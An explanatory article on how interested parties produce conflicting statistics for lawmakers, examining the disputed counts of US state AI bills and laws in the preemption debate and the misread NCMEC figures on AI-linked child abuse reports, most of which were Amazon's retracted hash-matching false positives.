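# Conflicting Statistics from Interested Parties in AI and Technology Lawmaking

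## What are conflicting statistics, and how do they reach lawmakers?

Conflicting statistics are different numbers on the same question that opposing sides present to the same lawmakers. In 2025, for example, a critic of US state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) could truthfully say that state legislators had filed over 1,000 AI bills that year, while a defender could truthfully answer that states had passed 26 laws placing duties on companies that build or use AI. Both figures appear in MultiState.ai's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from a firm that tracks legislation for hundreds of clients.

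Disputes like this are common in technology lawmaking, and in many of them every number is accurate. The numbers mostly come from interested parties, meaning people or organizations that stand to gain or lose from the law under debate. Companies and their trade associations are the most obvious examples. Campaign groups are interested parties too, because they raise money and support by pointing to the problem they campaign about, as are government agencies, because a new law may expand their budgets and powers.

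Most of the numbers in question are descriptive statistics, meaning counts, shares, rates or averages that describe how things are. A causal estimate is a number for the effect of some cause, such as how many jobs a law destroyed, and a forecast is a number for what will happen. Anyone with the records and the counting rule can check a descriptive statistic. A causal estimate relies on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly, and nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives.

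In debate, people mistake one kind of statistic for another. After Congress dropped a proposed ban on enforcing state AI rules in the summer of 2025, the law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that the ban would have stopped more than 1,000 bills "in their tracks". Goodwin was using a count of bills as an estimate of the ban's effect. According to MultiState.ai, on average fewer than 15 percent of bills introduced in state legislatures become law, so most of the 1,000 would probably have failed even without the ban.

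### Three kinds of dispute

Two honestly produced statistics on the same question can differ because people count different things, define the category differently, or compare the figure with different baselines. An invented town with delivery robots on its pavements illustrates all three.

Suppose the town council asks how much trouble the robots cause. Campaigners report 1,000 complaints last year, and the robot company reports 200 complainants. Both are right, because the average complainant wrote five times and the campaigners counted every letter. Neither count is the natural measure of trouble. The council needs the first to judge the workload of its complaints office and the second to know how many residents are unhappy.

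Next the council asks how many robots there are. The company says 50 and the campaigners say 400. This time both sides are counting machines, but they disagree about which machines are robots. The company includes only those that steer themselves from shop to door, while the campaigners also include 350 carts that an operator steers by remote control.

Delivery robots hurt 20 people last year and 30 this year, so the campaigners announce a 50 percent rise in injuries. Over the same period deliveries went from 100,000 to 300,000, so the company announces that the injury rate halved, from 20 to 10 per 100,000 deliveries. Both sides accept the count of 30. The campaigners compare it with last year's total, which is their baseline, meaning the year, place, group or standard with which someone compares a figure. The company first divides each year's injuries by that year's deliveries, which are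 its denominator, meaning the total used to calculate a share or rate. A third party could use bicycle couriers as the baseline and get a different answer.

More data will settle only some kinds of dispute, so it helps to know which kind one is looking at. If nobody had logged the deliveries, requiring the company to log them would help resolve the argument about injuries. Logs can't settle whether a remote-controlled cart is a robot, however. The council has to decide that, and the sensible answer depends on what its law is for. Real disputes also tend to mix the three kinds. In the dispute over state AI laws, one side counts bills and the other counts laws, and one side includes anything related to AI while the other includes only duties on private companies.

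### The origin of the subject

The subject goes back to Max Singer's essay "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers", published in 1971 and reprinted in *The Arizona Skeptic* (1992). Officials and researchers were then repeating that heroin addicts in New York City stole $2 billion to $5 billion of property a year. They reasoned that 100,000 addicts at $30 a day need $1.1 billion a year, and that addicts must steal about four times as much because dealers in stolen goods pay only about a quarter of what an item is worth. Singer instead estimated how much there was to steal. He assumed that addicts shoplifted 1 percent of everything the city's shops sold ($150 million), committed half a million burglaries at $200 each ($100 million) and carried out every mugging in the city, and still reached only some $300 million. The accepted number was about ten times too high. In *Telling the Truth About Damned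 Lies and Statistics*, the sociologist Joel Best (2001) shows how a number can change as people repeat it. The Children's Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, wrote in 1994 that the number of American children killed each year by guns had doubled since 1950. A 1995 journal article reworded this to say that the number had doubled *every year* since 1950, and a graduate student copied the sentence into a dissertation proposal. Taken literally, it means 35 trillion dead children in 1995. Best calls such a garbled figure a mutant statistic. He points out that the original also needed careful reading, because the American population had grown by about 73 percent over the same period and some of the Fund's statistics on violence covered everyone under 25.

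Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, returned to the heroin figures and found a large constituency for keeping them high and almost none for keeping them accurate. Agencies kept producing them because the public expected the government to know more than it did. Best (2005), in *Lies, Calculations and Constructions*, observes that the people who spread bad statistics are often sincere advocates who are not good with numbers. Reuter also argued that the heroin numbers survived chiefly because nothing depended on them. The government already thought the drug problem was big and would have responded in much the same way to a smaller figure. The same may be true of some numbers in technology lawmaking, but it is less likely when the number is itself the main reason given for acting, as it was in 2025 for people who wanted Congress to act because the states had filed so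 many bills.

### From advocate to statute book

Most of the well-documented disputes are American, so readers need a few terms of American procedure. A legislator introduces a bill by filing its text with one chamber of the legislature. Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. The bill normally goes to a committee, a small group of members who handle one subject, and most bills get no further. The committee may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses, and may then send the bill to the floor, which means the whole chamber, for debate and a vote. A bill in Congress usually becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. In a state, the governor signs. Other countries use other names, but nearly everywhere legislators introduce far more bills than they enact, so the number of bills introduced is a poor guide to the number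 of laws passed.

American states make their own laws on most subjects, but a federal law can override them, which is called preemption. The ban that Goodwin described would have preempted many state AI rules by stopping states from enforcing them for ten years. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) explains that supporters argued a "patchwork" of differing state laws burdens firms that operate across state lines. That argument depends partly on how many such laws there are, so people have an interest in counting them.

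A number usually first appears in a commissioned study or in a tracker, a database that lists bills on a subject under its own rules of inclusion. A press release puts it in a headline. Lobbyists include it in the short briefing they leave with a legislator's staff, who use it in a memo or in questions for a hearing. A witness then repeats it on the record, and a legislator quotes it on the floor. Finally, it appears in the findings, a list of factual statements near the beginning of some bills that explains why the legislature is acting. Numbers can also skip steps or return to earlier ones, as when a lobbyist quotes a newspaper that was quoting a hearing.

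The figure of 1,000 bills followed much of this path. As the House moved the ten-year ban forward, MultiState.ai's newsletter *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) reported 1,009 bills "related to AI", a category that includes study committees and funding for AI education. R Street, a think tank, also wrote of more than 1,000 "AI-related" bills, most of them in the states. In July, Goodwin wrote of more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills". These writers may not all have used the same tracker, but a bill that sets up a study committee is related to AI without regulating anyone. A lawyer for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cited the 1,000 bills at a policy retreat, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, put the number at 1,200.

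The smaller number, 26, also changed meaning as people repeated it. *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), an Institute for Family Studies memo responding to Sacks, describes the 26 laws as directly regulating AI companies. MultiState.ai had counted laws that put duties on developers, who build AI systems, or on deployers, who use them in their business. Deployers account for 16 of the 26, and they include food delivery platforms and public utilities, which few people would call AI companies. The firm's newsletter, *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), at one point introduced the 26 as laws with "broad" duties, although the underlying report classed most of them as narrow. The first change in meaning therefore came from MultiState.ai itself, in the week of publication, and it favored neither side in particular.

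Legislators can also make a number themselves. In the early 1950s the Kefauver Committee, a Senate committee that investigated gambling, had two estimates of the yearly "take": $12 billion from the California Crime Commission and $30 billion from Virgil Petersen of Chicago. It published $20 billion. Singer quotes a staff member's explanation in a footnote: "We picked $20 billion as the balance of the two." Splitting the difference is a good method only if the truth lies between the two sides, and nothing in the two estimates showed that it did.

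An argument that began with a statistic may appear in a bill's findings as a conclusion without the number. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which would stop states from enforcing many AI laws for five years. It went to the House science committee, and a press release from Baumgartner's office (2025) followed three days later. One of the bill's findings makes the causal claim that a patchwork of state rules creates conflicting requirements and can deter investment, but gives no figure or source. The list of findings begins with "The Congress finds", but Congress has not enacted the bill, so these are only findings the sponsor proposes. Another finding is that AI has no universal legal definition. If so, nobody can produce a count of AI laws that everyone else must accept.

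### Why staff take numbers from outside

Legislators usually leave the search for statistics to a small staff. A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent full-time staff (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*), who handle mail from the district as well as every subject the member votes on. On any given day, nearly one in five people working in a congressional office is an intern on the House payroll, according to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. Staff can get facts on a bill from think tanks, membership groups, trade associations or Congress's own support agencies, but only the support agencies are neutral.

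*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of senior congressional staff, in which 81 percent of those with an opinion felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. One Senate legislative director complained of offices that seek help from private parties "with conflicted interests" for work those offices lack the resources to do. Only 138 of about 2,700 people answered the survey, and overwhelmed staff may have been more likely to answer than others, or less likely because they were too busy. Conditions may also be improving, since the share of respondents who were very satisfied with Congress's access to nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

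Congressional staff do not simply believe lobbyists. HuffPost's *Having Real Influence on Capitol Hill* describes an older survey in which 41 percent of them rated lobbyists valuable for learning about policy issues. Larger shares said the same of colleagues, the national press, constituents and internet searches. This is only partly reassuring, because a search for the number of state AI bills will lead back to the trackers, law firms and think tanks that were already quoting it.

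Which outside numbers an office trusts depends a good deal on its party. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 senior staff in August 2016, and 49 percent of the Democrats but only 7 percent of the Republicans called information from unions very or extremely important to their advice. They also roughly tested how well staff know a descriptive statistic by asking what share of their constituents supported each of five policies. The staff's estimates were poor, and 91 percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Staff who had more contact with business and conservative groups, relative to liberal and mass-membership groups, were less likely to judge their constituents' views correctly. That is a correlation in a small sample with a response rate under 10 percent, and it concerns public opinion, which is harder to look up than a count of bills. But in an experiment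 within the survey, staff were also more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents when it came from a business than when it came from an ordinary constituent.

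## How many state AI bills are there?

Counts of the AI bills before American state legislatures in 2025 range from 56 to 1,208, and counts of the bills that became law range from 6 to 219, because compilers use different rules for what to include. State legislators introduced a little over 1,000 bills that touched on AI in some way, of which about 200 might have affected companies that build or use it. They enacted roughly 20 to 30 laws that put new duties on such companies. Supporters of preemption quote the 1,000 figure and opponents quote 26, but the two sides disagree about how far the states' rules conflict and how much that matters, which neither number measures.

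### From 1,000 bills to 1,200 "laws"

In May 2025, days before a House committee took up the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules (the "moratorium"), Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, urged Congress to override the states. They wrote that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. They acknowledged that a few of the bills were federal and that not all would pass. They also praised several kinds of bill included in the 1,000, such as studies of how government agencies use AI and Montana's "right to compute" law, which protects the public's access to computing power.

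Others dropped the qualifications. The Washington Times (2025), citing an analysis reviewed by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reported more than 1,000 "AI-focused" bills "in the last calendar year". MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists only 635 state bills and 107 in Congress for 2024, so the analysis probably covered a different period. At a hearing the same month as the Washington Times report, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the number as a reason for urgency. Gross (2025), in *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations*, paraphrased him as referring to more than 1,000 state "laws" introduced that year, though the error may be the reporter's. In June, Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that over a thousand state and local bills had "created a fragmented regulatory landscape".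 Bills that have not passed have no legal force, so they cannot have done that. The investment firm a16z was more exact, arguing in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that *some* of the 1,000 proposals would put significant costs on developers in other states.

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, the White House took up the number. A draft executive order that circulated in November 2025 stated that state legislatures had introduced "over 1,000 AI bills that threaten to undermine that innovative culture", according to Nextgov's *White House considers order to preempt state AI laws* (2025). President Trump signed the final order on December 11. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has no bill count. It argues that regulation by individual states "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory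 regimes", which does not depend on the number of bills. But the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the 1,000 bills as "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements".

That month, David Sacks mentioned both more than 1,200 state bills and over 100 enacted measures in a post on X, according to an article carried by Webull. Six weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said America could lose the AI race "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He may have been imagining that every bill passed, since his statement was conditional, but by MultiState's figures only about one in eight did.

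Sacks cited the 1,200 figure again in the spring of 2026, when the White House was promoting its own framework for preempting state rules. The Institute for Family Studies reports that he described these as bills introduced "this year", although the figure matches MultiState's total for 2025. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal framework. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the draft as a way to govern AI effectively and protect Americans from emerging risks. That argument for a federal law does not depend on the number of state bills.

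### What each tracker counts

MultiState runs the best-known tracker and uses one of the broadest definitions of an AI bill, which covers self-driving cars and facial recognition as well as chatbots. In November 2025 it counted 1,136 bills introduced and 136 enacted. Its year-end update, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, raised these counts to 1,208 and 144, and its tracker page lists 145 enacted.

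The AI Law Lab at Vanderbilt University builds a similarly broad database from legislative records. Winters and Weiland (2025) used it in *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group that favors regulation. They found 1,065 state bills "active" in 2025, of which governors had signed 219 by August 11. That is fewer bills than MultiState found but about 50% more laws, even though the count ended four months earlier in the year. The most likely explanation is that the database includes more bills that mention AI only in passing. For instance, legislatures have to pass a budget, so a budget with one line about AI is far more likely to become law than a bill devoted to AI.

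Other compilers count more narrowly. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from CAID, a research center at the University of Denver, separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" bills, where AI is a tool within another subject such as health. It lists 657 core bills in 2025. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, covers 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies, 20 of which had passed. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) keeps the shortest list, limited to bills that apply to private organizations in general. By July it had 56 bills, six of them passed. It excludes laws for one industry and laws on deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people (IAPP, *US state AI legislation*).

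A group's politics do not reliably predict how many bills or laws it counts. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported that the Transparency Coalition, which supports regulating AI, counted nearly 600 bills in 45 states during the fight over the moratorium. In October, the Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73 new laws in 27 states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports that the center found 159 AI laws for all of 2025 and listed 37 data center laws separately. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' association, runs a database that several other compilers use. It found AI bills in every state, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, according to Governing, a magazine for state and local officials.

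| Compiler | Counted in | Bills | Became law | What goes on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* | Nov. 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | Anything related to AI, including task forces, budgets, deepfake crimes and self-driving cars |
| MultiState, year-end update | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | Same |
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | Aug. 2025 | 1,065 | 219 | All AI bills active in 2025 |
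| University of Denver, CAID | All of 2025 | 657 | not given | Bills with AI as the main subject |
| Transparency Coalition | Oct. 2025 | nearly 600 | 73 | AI bills, as the group judges them |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Fall 2025 | 210 | 20 | Bills that could affect private companies; no crimes, elections, housing or public education |
| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | July 2025 | 56 | 6 | Bills that apply to private organizations generally |
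| New York University, in Brennen | All of 2025 | not given | 159 | AI laws; data center laws counted separately |
| NCSL, in Governing | All of 2025 | bills in 53 states and territories | not given | AI bills, including those in territories |

Trackers also disagree about growth. MultiState found fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and 1,208 in 2025, a sixfold rise. The Denver center found 328 core bills in 2023 and 657 in 2025, a doubling. The Denver center's category is narrower, yet it found more bills in 2023, so MultiState probably missed some that year, and part of its sixfold rise may come from better tracking.

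### What fills up a list of 1,000

Deepfake bills make up a quarter of the bills on MultiState's list and almost half of those signed into law. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counts 301 deepfake bills introduced and 68 signed. Most of the signed laws concern sexual deepfakes, and many of them punish the person who makes or shares the image but impose no requirements on the company that built the software. Nearly 23 percent of the deepfake bills passed, compared with 8 to 9 percent of the other bills on the list.

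Bills about the government's own use of AI are another large group. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, report a University of Florida analysis in which such bills made up 20 percent of the year's AI bills. The December order calls for a federal law but bars the White House's proposal from overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers, or how state governments buy and use AI. The 1,000 therefore include many bills that the administration says states should be free to pass.

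Counts also depend on how they treat task force and budget bills. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, searched state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition". They set a minimum number of matches for the vaguer terms to exclude bills like an Arizona measure on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. They also removed about 89 budget bills, and roughly 30 percent of the remaining 1,804 bills set up task forces. The Institute for Family Studies kept budget bills in its own study, and 43 of the 276 state laws it counted are spending measures, including Hawaii's funding for a university to forecast wildfires with AI.

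Procedure also adds to the totals. New York often needs two companion bills, one in each chamber, to make one law. MultiState counts both as introduced but combines them once enacted, so the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI models, counts as two bills and one law. Because New York usually introduces more AI bills than any other state, counting both bills raises the national total and lowers the share that pass.

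Two-year sessions distort the counts in the other direction. Of the 44 states in the second year of a session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, a sponsor who wants to try again must refile the bill, so the same text is counted twice. New Jersey and Virginia began their sessions in 2024, and two of the Virginia laws on MultiState's list for 2025 were signed in 2024. A count of bills "active" in 2026 will therefore include many already counted for 2025, and adding the two years' totals would count those bills twice.

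### How many laws put duties on companies?

By November 2025, MultiState had counted 1,136 bills introduced and 136 enacted. Of the enacted laws, 26 put mandates on private developers or deployers, which is 19 percent of the laws and 2.3 percent of the bills. By the end of the year there were 28 such laws, and both percentages were the same. The other 110 laws in November were 65 on deepfakes, 19 on government use and a different 26 with no mandates. MultiState's November report gives the share of bills enacted as 10 percent, but 136 out of 1,136 is 12 percent.

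The count of 26 depends on judgment as much as the count of 1,136 does. A New Mexico law on the list only requires the state's board of nursing to write standards for AI, so any duty on a private employer will come later, from the board. A Texas law places a duty on companies by requiring AI apps and websites to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request, but it is not on the list because MultiState put it with the deepfake laws. Other readers would remove a few laws or add some, but the total for 2025 would stay in the tens.

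Opponents of preemption also quote a second figure from the Institute for Family Studies, that 33 of the 276 AI laws states enacted from 2023 to 2025, or 12 percent, regulate developers or deployers specifically. The Institute must have left out some laws that MultiState counted, because its 33 laws come from only 12 states, while MultiState's 26 laws from 2025 alone come from 13. The difference of seven is therefore not the number of such laws that states passed in 2023 and 2024. The Institute's percentage also has a different denominator, because its 276 laws cover three years and are drawn from NCSL's database as well as MultiState's.

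A supporter of preemption could use another number from the same memo. Under "consumer protections," the Institute lists 69 laws in 28 states, including limits on automated decisions, rules for chatbots and requirements to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Some of these laws apply to government agencies, and others overlap with the Institute's lists for health care and deepfakes. Still, the same author produced both this count and the figure of 33 laws in 12 states from the same set of laws.

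### Do the critics' numbers hold up?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the bills during the moratorium fight in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025). He estimated that roughly 40 percent of them were not really about AI, that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, and that roughly 80 percent of state bills never become law. Applying these shares in turn to 1,000 bills leaves 600, then 60, then 12. MultiState's November list has ten laws with mandates on developers, which is close to the 12 from Adler's rough method.

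His best-known figure is smaller than the 60 and easy to misuse. He wrote that he would be surprised if more than "40 or so" proposed state bills a year mattered for *frontier* AI development, or work on the most advanced models. That estimate doesn't cover bills that matter only to users of AI, such as a hospital that uses it to read scans or a landlord who uses it to set rents. Most of MultiState's 26 laws apply to deployers like these, so 40 is the wrong number for them, even if it suits a company like OpenAI.

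Winters and Weiland compare 1,000 AI bills with the nearly 250,000 bills of all kinds that state legislators introduced in the last legislative year, and call the AI share, 0.4 percent, "a drop in the bucket". The arithmetic is right, but the share is small because the total is so large, and the thousands of bills about fishing licenses and school buses do not make it easier for a company to obey the laws that apply to it. The same bills look numerous when compared with the previous year, since MultiState's count was 90 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Frazier and Thierer's "almost eight a day" also sounds high, but it leaves out the total, which at 250,000 a year is nearly 700 bills a day.

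The two critics also disputed the idea that Democratic states dominate. They found that 136 of the 219 laws, or 62 percent, came from states that Trump won in 2024. But Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62 percent, so states on each side averaged 4.4 laws. The critics ranked California 12th for laws signed, using data from August 11, before its governor had acted on many of that year's bills. Their article appeared in time for a House hearing on state AI laws that September, but by November California had eight of MultiState's 26 laws with private mandates, more than any other state.

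Opponents of the moratorium who answered with the number of *new* laws also left out existing ones. Cantwell (2025) points out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the House text would have barred states from enforcing both new and existing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. For example, a dozen states had restricted police use of facial recognition before 2023, and no count for 2025 includes those laws. As estimates of how many laws the moratorium would have affected, 1,000 is much too high and 26 is too low. Nobody seems to have published a count that used the moratorium's own definitions.

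### The case for preemption without the 1,000

Supporters of preemption have a better argument than the bill count, and it doesn't depend on there being many laws. In a December 2025 radio interview, transcribed in The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), Sacks said that almost all the major AI companies are in California, so California's rules become the rules for the whole country and governors of other states can do nothing about it. MultiState's list partly supports him. Only five of its 26 laws are not limited to one industry or use, and three of those five are Californian. One of the three, SB 53, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing risk.

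In the same interview Sacks argued that 50 states would each copy SB 53 with their own definitions, regulators and deadlines, and that start-ups would suffer most. This seems to conflict with his point about California. If one state's law governs the whole market, companies have one rule to follow, and the complaint is that Californians chose it for everyone else. The burden grows only if other states add requirements that complying with California's law does not satisfy. Some have begun to do so. New York enacted a similar law, and Illinois legislators passed one in 2026 that adds yearly outside audits. But that is only three states, and SB 53 applies only to large developers, so it is a poor example of a law that harms start-ups.

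The point about definitions is stronger, and supporters of preemption are not the only ones who make it. The Future of Privacy Forum found that states define "AI", "frontier model", "generative AI" and "chatbot" differently, and it expects the differences to matter more as more bills pass. Frazier and Thierer list open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions", which courts in each state would have to interpret. They also quote Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's broad AI law in 2024 and warned at the time that a patchwork would create "a complex compliance regime". A company that operates nationally has to read every law to see whether it is covered, including laws that turn out not to apply.

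Laws can differ without contradicting each other, though. California requires the operator of a companion chatbot to say that it is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Maine bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they disclose that it is not. A company that follows the California rule everywhere would probably comply with Maine's too, though it would still have to pay for legal advice and for meeting the stricter rule. Adler asked critics of state laws to name the contradictions, which would be more informative than another count of bills.

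The Institute for Family Studies goes too far the other way when it finds a "consensus" in the state laws. Its evidence is that many states legislate on the same subjects, such as deepfakes, transparency and child safety. But legislators can share a concern and still write incompatible rules, and the Institute concedes that the laws differ in their definitions and language. It also accepts that a narrowly written federal preemption could be useful, so on that question it is closer to some supporters of preemption than the difference between 33 and 1,200 suggests.

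### The count in 2026

New York University counted 109 state AI laws enacted in 2026 by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Only 29 states had passed one, down from 39, but those states averaged 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have deterred some states but found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money at stake. The gap with 2025 may shrink, since ten of the 21 states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session.

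Chatbot bills are the year's best test of the patchwork claim. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, and 14 had passed by July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) calls the result "increasingly fragmented". Brennen reports that most of the 14 laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025 but differ significantly on age checks and parental control, where Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter. Both descriptions fit, because chatbot companies now face a common core of duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, plus others that vary by state.

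The industry still cites the volume of bills. On December 1, 2026, the CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, announced that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation that year. It also argued that varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards raise the cost of compliance. This argument depends on the text of the laws, and a company lawyer could check it by comparing the 14 chatbot laws.

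## How many reports of AI-generated child abuse images are there?

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation for the United States, received more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025. Only just over 7,000 of them concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). About 175,000 more concerned people who used AI tools on abuse images or tried to, and over 133,000 contained too little information to classify. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the reports and later withdrew nearly all of them as false alarms.

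For six months, newspapers and members of Congress took an earlier version of this count to mean that there were a very large number of AI-made images. Almost everyone quoted the same number, unlike in the fight over state AI laws, where each side had its own number and a reason to attack the other's.

### One box on a form

Federal law requires an online company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to file a report with NCMEC, a private nonprofit that makes the reports available to the police. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, NCMEC's testimony to a Senate committee, Coffren (2025) points out that the law does not require companies to look for such material, or to give substantive and consistent information when they find it.

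The reporting form has a single box labeled "Generative AI". *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, quotes NCMEC's technical instructions, which say that ticking the box means the reporter believes the file contains AI-generated content. Pfefferkorn had studied the subject with colleagues and interviewed NCMEC in February 2025. They found that companies also ticked the box for several other reasons. A user might have typed a request for an abuse image, or uploaded an existing photograph along with a prompt. Or the company might have found an existing photograph of a real child, made without AI, in the data it was collecting to train a model. A company could explain its reason in a free-text field but didn't have to.

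Even if the box were always ticked correctly, it would show the number of reports rather than the number of images, because one report can contain several files. In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports on all subjects, containing 61.8 million files.

### From 4,700 reports to a Senate bill

NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in 2023 and received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 the New York Times reported a figure of 485,000 for the first half of 2025. The story, carried by The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), called them reports of "AI-generated CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). It attributed 380,000 of them to Amazon and 75,000 to OpenAI, while Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had filed fewer than 30. A reader could easily have concluded that Amazon's AI products were generating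 abuse images on a huge scale. When the Times asked Amazon to comment, the company pointed to a report on its website.

Other coverage, such as Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*, repeated the description, and within two weeks it had reached the Senate. On July 22 John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill to encourage AI developers to screen their training data for known abuse material. The Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) says that "AI-generated material has proliferated at an alarming rate," citing the "nearly half a million incidents" in NCMEC's count. That count was the wrong argument for the bill, because most of the reports came from a company that was already screening its training data, which is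 what the bill would encourage.

NCMEC described the reports more carefully than the Times had, but it did not correct the misreading. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), published in September, gave 440,419 reports for the same six months, about 45,000 fewer than the Times, without explaining the difference or breaking the number down. It quoted John Shehan, a senior official, as saying that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*, in the homeland security trade publication HSToday, attributed the increase to growing misuse of AI to create sexual content involving children.

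In December, Lauren Coffren, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI-related reports were "skyrocketing". Her written testimony listed the 440,419 reports right after the 67,000 for 2024 and called the change a 6,343 percent increase. But that percentage is based on the 6,835 reports from the first half of 2024. Compared with all of 2024, the increase was about 560 percent.

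Coffren also gave part of the true explanation, writing that the rise was "partially attributable" to a handful of AI companies that had begun screening for known abuse material. But in a footnote to that sentence she claimed that the volume showed how prevalent offenders' use of AI was. That doesn't follow, because a company that finds old photographs in data copied from the web learns nothing from them about how offenders use AI. Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, was still using the figure in January 2026. Office of Congressman Joe Courtney's *Courtney Presses for AI Industry Accountability Amid Avalanche of Child Exploitation Reports* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry "has an obligation here".

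### What Amazon had found

Two weeks later, on January 29, 2026, a Bloomberg story carried in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had automatically compared the data it was gathering to train its models with a database of known abuse images of real victims. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports, most of them from Amazon.

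Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, asking it to correct the public record and to replace the single box with more specific choices. The Amazon reports made up 78 percent of the Times's 485,000, so at least that share had involved no AI-generated images. NCMEC agreed that the form needed more detail and said it had started to modernize the system, but it put most of the blame on Amazon, whose reports had contained neither the files nor their digital fingerprints.

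Bloomberg's headline that Amazon had found a "high volume" of abuse material in its training data was also wrong. Later in the story, the spokesperson said that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, or innocent items flagged by mistake. Of the 1,098,047 items that Amazon reported in 2025, its reviewers had confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, according to Amazon (2026), a letter to the Senate dated April 22. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60 percent, were false positives, and Amazon had retracted them.

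The threshold explains how this could happen. Matching tools reduce each image to a short code called a hash and compare it with the hashes of images that analysts have already confirmed. If a tool accepts only identical files, anyone can evade it by cropping or re-saving a picture. Many tools therefore use hashes that stay similar after small changes to an image, and the operator sets the threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to have a similar hash.

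In a very large collection, even a rare mistake produces many false matches. Amazon says in its yearly report on abuse material that it scanned "billions" of items. If the number was two billion, the tool wrongly flagged only about one innocent item in 1,800, yet it produced 250 false matches for every true one because so few of the items were abuse images.

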